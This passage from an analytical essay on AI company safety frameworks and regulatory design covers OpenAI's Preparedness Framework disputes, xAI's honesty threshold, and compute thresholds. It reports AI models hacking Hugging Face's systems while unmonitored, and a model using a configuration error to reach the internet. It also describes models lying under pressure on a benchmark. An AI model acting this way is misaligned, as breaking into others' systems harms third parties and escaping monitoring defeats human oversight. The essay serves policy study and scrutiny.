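The critics' reading fits the wording better. The requirement appears in the column for requirements, without a condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had read it the same way long before the dispute, treating cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The framework describes the danger from a misaligned hacker model only for models that are also autonomous, so a model without autonomy would not pose the danger that the safeguards address. Another table's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. That could cover every High model or only the autonomous ones.

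The watchdog relied on the letter of the rule and the company on its purpose, a reversal of their usual roles. OpenAI's argument depended, however, on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. OpenAI had assumed the worse case when it could not tell whether the model was High, but when it could not tell for certain whether the model had long-range autonomy, it settled on the answer that required less of it. The safety report described the model as proficient in "autonomous operations" and able to make coherent progress over long tasks, which falls short of the framework's definition but is not far from it.

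OpenAI decided the matter itself. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. California's attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The promise to halt development

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for a Critical model.

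In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Several critics thought this triggered the halt. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" they had. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

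Johnston also pointed out which words were open to dispute. A model may find several serious flaws without showing that it can exploit flaws of every severity, including those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The word "many" is also open to dispute, since the critics were arguing mainly from one attack. The alternative test doesn't require a range of flaws, but someone still has to decide whether the strategy was novel and the target hardened. OpenAI held most of the evidence on both questions.

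The promise was also loosely worded. "Further development" could mean work on the dangerous model alone or on its successors too. OpenAI could also end a halt by specifying new standards, without any outsider's approval. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It promised a review with outside advisers and said in its account of the incident that it would take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have Critical capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, called it the first model to receive that rating, and said that Astra had played no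 part in the July incident. OpenAI had therefore not rated either of the July models Critical.

The evidence about Astra gives some idea of how OpenAI applies the test. In expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that opening a web file let it run commands on the computer itself. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Johnston had suggested that Critical might require about this level of capability, but OpenAI's framework had not made that clear in advance.

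OpenAI did slow its work, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work task by task. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

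These steps were expensive, and OpenAI took them before it had rated any model Critical, which is evidence against simple bad faith. But they did not amount to a halt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement. Officially, then, OpenAI never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so its promise to halt never took effect. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it was unsure whether the model met that rating.

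The July incident also reopened the argument about misalignment safeguards. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which looked like long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. But the framework required them for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have argued that a test is not a deployment. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards it used on released models at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where the models were most dangerous.

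On 18 August OpenAI undertook to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company as already rewriting its main security document, and Constantin reported its view that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI changed its practice first:

- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.
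- If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- Code written by a model has to run in stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems.
- OpenAI now wants evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the safeguards in stages. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught one using a configuration error to reach the internet. But it was still rating new models as High or Critical and does not appear to have published a successor to the April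 2025 framework, so it has changed much of what it does without publicly settling what the disputed words mean.

A court may now judge OpenAI's conduct on other grounds. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. It sued in mid-November, and in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) it accused OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California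 AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI cannot define it in a framework, so a judge could rule for the state without deciding whether any model was Critical.

### xAI's number and Google's adjectives

Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a much more precise rule in August 2025. It used MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply, because the model was for coding. Gallagher objected that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

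There was little room to dispute the numerical limit, so the disagreement was over which models it covered. This resembles Chrysler's classification of the PT Cruiser, except that xAI could decide the category itself. It may be reasonable to treat a coding model differently, since few people rely on one for truthful conversation, but xAI could have written that exception into the framework a week earlier. According to Gallagher, xAI relied on the exception only for a model well over the limit, which makes this the hardest of the five disputes to explain as an honest reading of ambiguous wording.

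xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but evidently means dishonesty, since she places it just below the limit. The score complied with the rule, and nothing in her account suggests that xAI trained the model to land there. It also says little about safety. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would score 49% or less about one time in ten by chance. In any case, few people would choose 50% as the point at which lying becomes unacceptable.

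Google's framework had the opposite weakness. It committed the company to safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model more time to reason. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

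The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out additional evaluations and judged the model fit for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate safety report for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days Google had cited the evaluation of the older model.

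That inference is plausible, but Google may still have kept its promise. As Gallagher quotes it, the commitment is to evaluate, so if Google did the additional evaluations, the complaint is about publishing them. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the effect of the update, because Deep Think had longer to reason, and a better score on puzzles is only indirect evidence of dangerous abilities. "Meaningful" and "material" are standards that require judgment within Google's own rules, and Google decided what they meant when somebody asked. It gave different reasons for the same conclusion in its two answers, and outsiders could not check either.

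### Separate documents for the law

The dispute over Anthropic concerns which of its safety documents counts under the law. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed promises to add particular safeguards, or pause, as its models became more capable. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher charges that the new document is much weaker because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises in the earlier policy therefore had no legal force, and Anthropic could revise them without changing its legal framework. It did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Gallagher reports no answer from Anthropic to this charge.

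An auditor who read every clause of the compliance document correctly would probably find that Anthropic complied, as Gallagher says, because Anthropic had designed the document to be easy to satisfy. A less cynical explanation for the design is that if a state can fine a company for breaking any promise in its framework, the company's lawyers will want fewer promises in it. Anthropic chose to put its legal commitments in a separate document, which lets it keep making ambitious promises in public, though readers have to remember which ones the state can enforce.

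OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law and as a public summary for the European code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This change may affect the disputes over wording. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California. By July, when critics invoked the promise to halt, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

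### Who reads the rule

None of these disputes has produced evidence of intent like the Lehman controller's remark that the repo deals had no substance, so timing is the next best guide. A company that honestly finds its rule unclear can say so and correct it before it has a model to release. OpenAI explained its reading of the autonomy condition in the same document that announced the model, and xAI's exception for coding benefited a model that had already failed the test. Both readings were suspiciously convenient, though the companies may have been sincere.

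Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described how sincere people come to such readings. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. The German banks had a comparable incentive, and their estimates gradually fell without any evidence of outright fraud. A company's rules may therefore weaken even if it is less cynical than the companies in Mowshowitz's first claim, which are willing to have lawyers look for loopholes in the wording.

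Nobody knows how often this happens. The Midas Project looks for broken commitments and publishes the ones it believes it has found, so its cases can't show how many commitments companies keep. The disputes involve only four of the twelve companies on METR's list. Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower, but nobody has a second, impartial reading of every clause in every framework. The accounts given here of the xAI, Google and Anthropic disputes also come from the accuser. The case against OpenAI is easier to assess because the company's framework and safety reports are public, but the February dispute doesn't show that the missing safeguards caused harm.

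When the parties to a contract disagree about an unclear term, courts often read it against the side that drafted it, partly to discourage careless or crafty drafting. Unclear wording in safety frameworks has instead helped the drafter, because the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant and whether the company had broken it. Lehman, by contrast, had to find a law firm willing to sign an opinion on a standard that other people had written. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let outsiders examine its work more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors may well disagree with the company about what a clause requires, but under the April 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership still decides which safeguards a model needs, overseen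 by a committee of the company's board.

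## Why rules that must bind bad actors burden everyone else

If a regulator expects companies to interpret its rules the way xAI interpreted its own honesty limit, it can write stricter rules. But Mowshowitz's second claim is that careful companies then have to follow them too. An invented example shows how large that burden could be and what it depends on.

Suppose companies submit projects for approval. Each project has a true risk between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A risk of up to 60 is acceptable, but the regulator sees only the score that the company reports. Honest companies report the true risk, while companies that game the system can report a score 20 points lower, much as the German banks lowered their default estimates.

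If the limit is 60, a gamer can win approval for a project with a true risk of 80 by reporting it as 60. To stop every unsafe project, the regulator has to lower the limit to 40. Gamers lose none of their safe projects, because they can report a true risk of 60 as 40 and still pass. An honest firm with a true risk of 50 reports 50 and fails. Honest firms therefore lose every project with a risk between 40 and 60, a third of their safe projects, even though they did nothing to make the tighter limit necessary.

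More generally, if gamers can remove *k* points, the limit has to be 60 − *k*, and honest firms lose *k*/60 of their safe projects. They lose half when *k* is 30, and when *k* is 60 the regulator would have to refuse nearly everything, which is one way to understand Mowshowitz's remark that no reasonable rule can cover some gaps. The regulator also has to know *k*. If it allows for 20 points and a gamer finds a way to remove 30, projects with a true risk of 70 get through.

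Legislators sometimes make this adjustment on purpose. Gilbert, writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, calls the result an insincere rule, one that is stricter than its makers want. He expects such rules to be more common where people break the law as far as they can get away with. A town that wants traffic to move at 60 km/h might post a limit of 50 because it knows drivers will exceed it by ten. A driver who obeys the sign loses time, and she may eventually decide to drive like everyone else. Honest firms in the example face the same temptation, since a firm with a true risk of 50 could misreport its score slightly without endangering anybody. A strict limit can therefore lead honest firms to game the rule. It can also lead them to make their projects safer, in which case society gets some benefit from the added expense.

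### An official who can recognise honest firms

Suppose an official applies the limit of 60 to firms she trusts and 40 to the rest. She recognises 90% of honest firms but also wrongly trusts a share *e* of the gamers. The other 10% of honest firms still lose a third of their safe projects, so wrongful refusals fall to 3.3% of all honest firms' safe projects. A gamer she trusts can release projects with true risks between 60 and 80, which are a fifth of its projects, so unsafe releases are 0.2*e* of all gamers' projects.

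If honest firms submit 800 of every 1,000 projects, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Safe projects refused | Unsafe projects released |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 for everyone | 0 | 40 |
| Limit of 40 for everyone | 160 | 0 |
| Official who wrongly trusts 10% of gamers | 16 | 4 |
| Official who wrongly trusts 30% of gamers | 16 | 12 |

Let *B* be the loss from refusing a safe project and *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe one. Compared with the strict rule, the official rescues 144 safe projects and releases 40*e* unsafe ones. Discretion does better when 144*B* is greater than 40*eH*, or

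*e* < 3.6 × *B*/*H*.

If an unsafe release does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the official can afford to trust up to 36% of gamers. If it does a hundred times as much, she can trust only 3.6%. At a thousand times, she can be fooled by about one gamer in 280. (If *H* is less than four times *B*, the strict rule is a mistake anyway, because a limit of 60 for everyone would cost less.)

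The condition depends on how much more likely the official is to trust an honest firm than a gamer. She must be at least 2.5 times as likely to trust the honest firm when *H* is ten times *B*, and at least 25 times as likely when *H* is a hundred times *B*. An official who trusted firms at random would never outperform the better of the two fixed limits.

Catastrophic stakes can therefore favour the strict rule. Somebody who believes that a badly built AI system could kill millions has more reason to fear a trusting official than somebody who expects AI to cause ordinary accidents. But this official can only relax the limit, whereas the official in the permit office wanted to refuse a company that had met every requirement. Letting her refuse projects doesn't allow any more unsafe ones, though she may turn down safe ones by mistake. Her power to refuse is most useful when the regulator has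 underestimated *k*. High stakes are a much stronger reason to stop officials from waiving a safety rule than to stop them from demanding more than it requires.

The break-even point also depends on the share of honest firms. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, is supposed to have said that 20% of regulated people will comply with any regulation, 5% will try to evade it, and 75% will comply as long as they think the 5% will be caught. The Cato Institute calls this a widely attributed aphorism, and *Building Better Compliance*, a response in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that scholars and practitioners still cite it. The figures are a rule of thumb, not a measurement. If 95% of firms are honest, an official facing harms a hundred times as large as *B* can trust up to 17% of gamers and still break even. If her mistakes let evaders get away with it and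 the middle group joins them, only 20% of firms remain honest and she can trust only about 0.2% of gamers.

A less obvious drawback of a strict limit is that it can hide whether the limit is still needed. *Loopholes*, by Chung and Fortnow, summarises a similar point that the economists Jehiel and Newman made about contracts in 2012. In their theory, a contract without loopholes is wastefully expensive when cheating is impossible, but if everybody always uses such contracts, nobody finds out whether cheating has become impossible. A regulator that keeps the limit at 40 will see no unsafe releases whether or not any gamers remain, so it has little evidence to justify relaxing the limit.

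### How precise a rule should be

Economists and lawyers worked on parts of this trade-off long before anyone applied it to AI. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) is an early treatment. In Chung and Fortnow's summary, a rule draws a precise boundary between good and bad behaviour, but perhaps in the wrong place, while a standard draws a noisy boundary, which is worse for people who dislike risk. For honest firms, the limit of 40 is precise but in the wrong place, and the official's judgment gives them a better boundary that they can't see clearly.

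*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the conduct the policymaker wanted. Diver's example is a rule for retiring airline pilots. "No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday" is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds congruent, but people will disagree about whom it covers. Tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors might be transparent and congruent, but would be laborious to use. Adding an exception to the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots would make the rule vague, and an exception for pilots who can "press 150 pounds and run five miles in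 40 minutes" would be clear but would test the wrong thing.

The Federal Aviation Administration chose the sixtieth birthday as the cutoff for airline pilots in 1959, while admitting that its data did not identify an age at which flying became dangerous. It then denied every petition for an exemption, mainly because it was hard to tell a safe sixty-year-old from an unsafe one. A panel of medical experts reviewed the available tests in 1981 and found none that predicted loss of function accurately enough to replace age. An official with discretion would have approved safe and unsafe pilots at similar rates, and each mistaken approval would have put a planeload of passengers at risk. The invented example also favours the strict rule under those conditions. Evasion was a lesser concern. Diver thought it would be rare, because flying an airliner is a visible activity and the airlines would help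 to enforce the rule. Diver judged the balance close enough that even a modest saving in administrative costs justified keeping the rule. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.

So a rule may have to be too strict even if everybody acts in good faith, because nobody can measure the danger well. This weakens one inference from Mowshowitz's claim. An official who is allowed to consider a company's character can correct for bad faith, but she can correct for ignorance only if she knows something the people who wrote the rule did not.

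Diver expected licensing criteria to be vaguer than prohibitions, and his reasons support giving officials discretion over permits. Officials deciding whether to grant a licence must predict complicated effects, such as how a new bank will affect its competitors, and simple criteria are a poor basis for such predictions. Licensing decisions are also relatively rare, so officials have time to consider each one. Kaplow likewise thinks that detailed judgment is worth more when an official decides about future behaviour, because her decision controls that behaviour directly.

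Permits for frontier AI would be few and important, as this argument requires. However, Diver also assumed that criteria for bank charters select applicants and have little effect on how anyone behaves. Criteria for AI permits would probably affect behavior, because a developer would design its security, tests and monitoring to satisfy the official. Vague criteria could therefore lead it to take the wrong precautions.

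### The cost to good borrowers

Computer scientists have proved a version of the claim that resisting gaming burdens people who deserve approval. The setting for Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, is an institution that publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change whatever the rule measures. Borrowers, for instance, open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores. The study defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost, among people who deserve acceptance, of doing the least that would get them accepted:

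social burden = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1 ].

Here *x* describes the person as she is, *x*′ is any altered description that the rule would accept, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *x*′. The condition *y* = 1 restricts the average to people who deserve acceptance, such as borrowers who will repay.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Applicants can make their chance look better than it is, but each ten points costs them half of what the loan is worth to them, so they will pay for at most 20 points. If the bank raises its threshold to 70%, an applicant with a true chance of 45% gives up, and one with a true chance of 60% pays for ten points and gets the loan. The bank again lends to exactly the people it wanted. But the applicant with a 60% chance has spent half the value of her loan to show that she met the bank's original standard,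 and one with a 50% chance has spent all of it.

Milli and colleagues proved that this is a general pattern. Any threshold that makes the institution more accurate than the one it would have chosen if nobody gamed also raises the social burden. The sensible choices run from that original threshold up to the one that makes the institution most accurate. Going higher reduces accuracy and increases the burden further. Earlier research concentrated on the two ends of this range, but Milli and colleagues expect the right choice usually to lie between them. The invented example favours one end or the other only because it treats a project at 61 as just as harmful as one at 80. If harm rose gradually above 60, the best single limit could fall between the two ends.

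The theorem assumes that looking like a better candidate always takes more effort, and that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond this way in practice, and suggest that an institution could raise its threshold gradually as applicants learn to game it. In their model, the institution also has no information about applicants beyond the published measure. The result therefore supports the claim that rules that can't account for good faith must burden deserving people, but it provides no evidence that officials can recognize good faith.

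The burden is also unequal. If altering the measured features is twice as hard for one group as for another otherwise identical group, the first group bears twice the burden, and every increase in the threshold widens the gap. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold therefore added more to the burden on black borrowers, though the researchers assumed rather than measured how hard it is to improve a score by one point. In AI, a small developer with no compliance department might similarly find it much harder than a large one to document that its model is safe.

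### Rear exits for a smelter's lunchrooms

The best-known account of how careful companies experience strict rules is *Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982). It opens with Al Schaefer, the director of worker safety at a large aluminium company. A union safety officer and a regional official of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) both thought the company took safety seriously. OSHA still inspected its plants 30 to 50 times a year and issued an average of 225 citations annually.

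In one case, an OSHA inspector cited a smelter under a regulation that required a second exit from public gathering places such as restaurants. The inspector had applied it to ten small lunchrooms near the furnaces. OSHA reasoned that molten aluminium might spill into the side corridors, start a fire and trap the workers. Schaefer replied that nothing like this had happened in 15 years and that the rooms were built of cinder block, so only the wooden door could burn. Adding the exits would cost $6,000 a room, or $60,000 in total, which he said he could use for "real risk reduction in plenty of other places".

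Bardach and Kagan did not investigate the incident, and they wrote OSHA's answer themselves after interviewing officials from several agencies. The answer is roughly that OSHA covers nearly five million workplaces, and a manual with a rule to suit every hazard in each of them would be enormous. Companies can apply for a variance if they protect workers in another way. Inspectors may not waive a rule on the spot, because that would expose them to manipulation, bribery and perhaps intimidation, and not all 3,000 of them have the training or character to use that power well. The answer concludes that if the system has to make mistakes, it should err on the side of safety.

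Mowshowitz's argument starts from companies that can't be trusted, but OSHA also wanted a rule strict enough to work even when its worst inspector applied it. Honest companies then bear the burden of a rule designed around distrust of both companies and inspectors.

Bardach and Kagan call a rule unreasonable at the rule level if its total costs exceed its benefits, and at the site level if it makes no sense where an inspector applies it. A rule requiring second exits could save many lives in restaurants and still waste $60,000 at the smelter. They thought public resentment came mostly from such encounters and little from the total cost of regulation. The main expense for Schaefer's company was complying with the rules, since it paid only $25,000 in fines over seven years, about $16 per citation.

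Robert Katzmann, reviewing the book in *Political Science Quarterly*, praised it but wanted more data on how common such unreasonableness was, and on how much of it was unavoidable in pursuing social goals. Some of it came from bad drafting. According to an article from the Cato Institute, OSHA's editors turned voluntary industry standards into law by changing "should" to "shall", and often cut the words that limited a standard to particular circumstances. One result was a regulation that forbade employees to put ice in drinking water. OSHA could have avoided that by editing more carefully, without giving inspectors any discretion.

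### Audits, penalties and better tests

Unlike the regulator in the invented example, who could only move the limit or trust an official, real regulators can also make gaming less profitable. Suppose approval is worth $10 million to a company that games the rule, and auditors pick one in ten approved projects at random and determine their true risk. If being caught costs the company more than $100 million, including the loss of the approval, gaming no longer pays. The regulator can then restore the limit of 60, and honest firms can go ahead with their safe projects again. Because the auditors choose projects at random, nobody has to decide which companies to trust.

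Such a scheme can be worthwhile even if it works imperfectly. If it deterred three quarters of gamers, a limit of 60 would release 10 unsafe projects per 1,000 instead of 40, and would beat the strict rule as long as *H* was less than 16 times *B*. Gray and Scholz, in their study of OSHA, *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, add that well-designed enforcement can correct some of the inefficiencies inherent in regulating by rules. But designing it takes judgment. Diver notes that an effective penalty depends on the chance of detection and on what the company gained, so the same act can call for different penalties, and any simple schedule of penalties will be too low for some offenders and too high for others. Officials may therefore still have discretion over penalties even when the rule itself is fixed.

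Penalties work less well against catastrophes, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns. A fine of ten times its assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. This is one of the main considerations in Steven Shavell's 1984 article comparing liability after an accident with safety regulation before it, which Posner singles out as a key work. Compulsory insurance can help, because it gives an insurer reason to check the company's precautions. The 2024 model bill would have allowed the agency to require it, and Mowshowitz welcomed that provision. But insurers can pay only so much too, and checks help only if the auditor can find the true risk. The supervisors of the German banks examined the banks' models closely and still missed the bias.

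Better proxies reduce the burden on honest firms. If a new test cut the amount that gamers could hide from 20 points to 5, the regulator could set the limit at 55, and honest firms would lose 40 safe projects per 1,000 instead of 160. The official's break-even point would stay at 3.6 × *B*/*H*, because her mistakes would shrink in the same proportion as the refusals she prevents, but the choice between her and the rule would matter much less.

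Better tests usually make a rule longer, but Kaplow observes that a more complex rule can lower total costs if it discourages companies from finding elaborate ways around it. Detail can also backfire in court. Chung and Fortnow tell a classroom story about an economist who wrote an extremely detailed contract for a house and forgot to mention the roof. When the house leaked, the judge reasoned that somebody so thorough must have considered the roof and decided that he didn't mind. In their model, adding a clause saying that the list is incomplete makes no difference, because any drafter could add it, whether or not he had overlooked something. A safety regulator that lists forty forbidden practices may therefore find it harder to persuade a judge that an unlisted practice was obviously forbidden too.

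### Certainty and delay

An honest firm whose project scores 50 knows that it will fail a limit of 40, so it never spends money on the project. If an official decides instead, the firm has a 90% chance of approval, but it finds out only after it has done the work. Suppose the work costs $100 million and an approved project would bring in $110 million. The expected revenue is $99 million, so even a firm indifferent to risk would drop the project. Uncertainty therefore prevents some of the projects that discretion was supposed to allow, mostly the less profitable ones. Cautious firms would drop more.

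Vague requirements can leave a company unsure what to do even when no official is judging its character. Breger (2024) complains in *Breach of Faith* that OSHA's performance standards, which prescribe a result instead of a method, often use criteria so subjective that companies don't clearly know what they must do. Raban, however, argues in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* that vague standards may serve capitalism and liberalism better than bright-line rules. A precise rule is of little use to someone who doesn't know the text or can't afford a lawyer to explain it, and a person who behaves sensibly may predict the outcome of a reasonableness test better than the outcome of a technical clause. This defence is more persuasive for small businesses than for frontier developers, which have plenty of lawyers.

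Bank charters show how unpredictable a licensing official can be. The US Comptroller of the Currency judged applicants on vague criteria, including whether their officers had reputations for "honesty and integrity", much as the model bill would have judged an AI developer's reputation. According to Diver, the Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Economic conditions and the quality of applicants may have changed over those years, but official policy changed too, and a Senate committee's staff found that the agency's own reviewers often disagreed with each other. A sound bank could have been refused a charter one year and granted one a few years later with the same plan. Diver still defended the vague criteria, because he thought precise ones would have predicted bank failures poorly and rejected applicants could reapply or seek a state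 charter. An AI developer refused a federal permit under the model bill could not have applied to a state instead.

Judgment also takes time. Checking a score against a limit may take an afternoon, but assessing a company's character and plans could take months. Every applicant must wait, including those that would have passed the strict rule. In the invented example, if the wait destroyed a quarter of the value of each safe project, discretion would have no advantage over the strict rule, even if the official never trusted a gamer. Mowshowitz worried about this because the bill would have required so many separate permits. He wondered whether the government would approve trivial changes quickly and still scrutinize those that brought real new risk.

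## What happens when circumstances change and the rule does not

A safety limit can become outdated when the measurement it relies on changes meaning. Mowshowitz's fourth claim is that AI regulators won't be able to leave their rules alone, because written requirements won't keep up with the technology. The airline pilots' age limit became outdated without anybody gaming the rule. Reaching 60 was at first a rough sign that a pilot might collapse in the cockpit. As 60-year-olds became healthier, the danger fell, and the limit grounded more safe pilots until Congress raised it.

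In 2024, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, named this failure governance misspecification. They borrowed the term from AI researchers, who call a goal misspecified if a system can score well on it without doing what its designers wanted. They call a rule misspecified when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose, because the drafters were careless or because technology changed in a way they did not foresee. The rule then does nothing useful or does harm. Unlike creative compliance, this requires no effort from the company, which can end up outside an outdated rule's scope through its ordinary business.

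### Why computation stopped tracking capability

AI laws that count training computation are the clearest current example. For a language model the count is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. European negotiators settled on their threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. The American figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed two months earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted its number.

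Computation was a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities in 2023. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which was noticeably more capable. A developer also knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts, but can only guess what the model will be able to do. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave reasons like these in 2024 when they defended compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger.

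The link has since weakened, partly because training became more efficient. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had been halving about every eight months, though the period could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. If it kept halving every eight months, a model that required 10^25 operations in December 2023 would have required about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later. By December 2026 it would require about 4.4 × 10^23, not much more than GPT-3 did.

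DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows that a threshold can miss a highly capable model. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 problems of an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations according to the formula, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The further training that taught it to reason added far fewer operations.

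DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. One of these, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on the same problems, although training it took fewer than 10^24 operations in total. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model of 2024, had scored 9.3%. New York's legislators anticipated this gap. The bill they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million, and distilling a small model costs a tiny fraction of that.

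The thresholds do not count computation that a model uses after training. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of those competition problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring method raised it to 93%. The computation used to train the model was the same in all three cases.

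An agency that wanted to update the number would first have to decide what it was for. To keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, the threshold would have had to fall by almost two thirds a year. To keep covering only the few most advanced models, it would have had to rise about fourfold a year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI found the largest training runs were growing. In 2023 the same number served both purposes, so nobody had to choose. By June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models from 12 developers above the European threshold, which hardly any model had reached when negotiators chose it. The threshold therefore covered a growing number of unremarkable models but missed R1.

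Even the assumption that a company's best model is its largest failed that summer. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because extra training in reasoning now improved performance more than making the model bigger.

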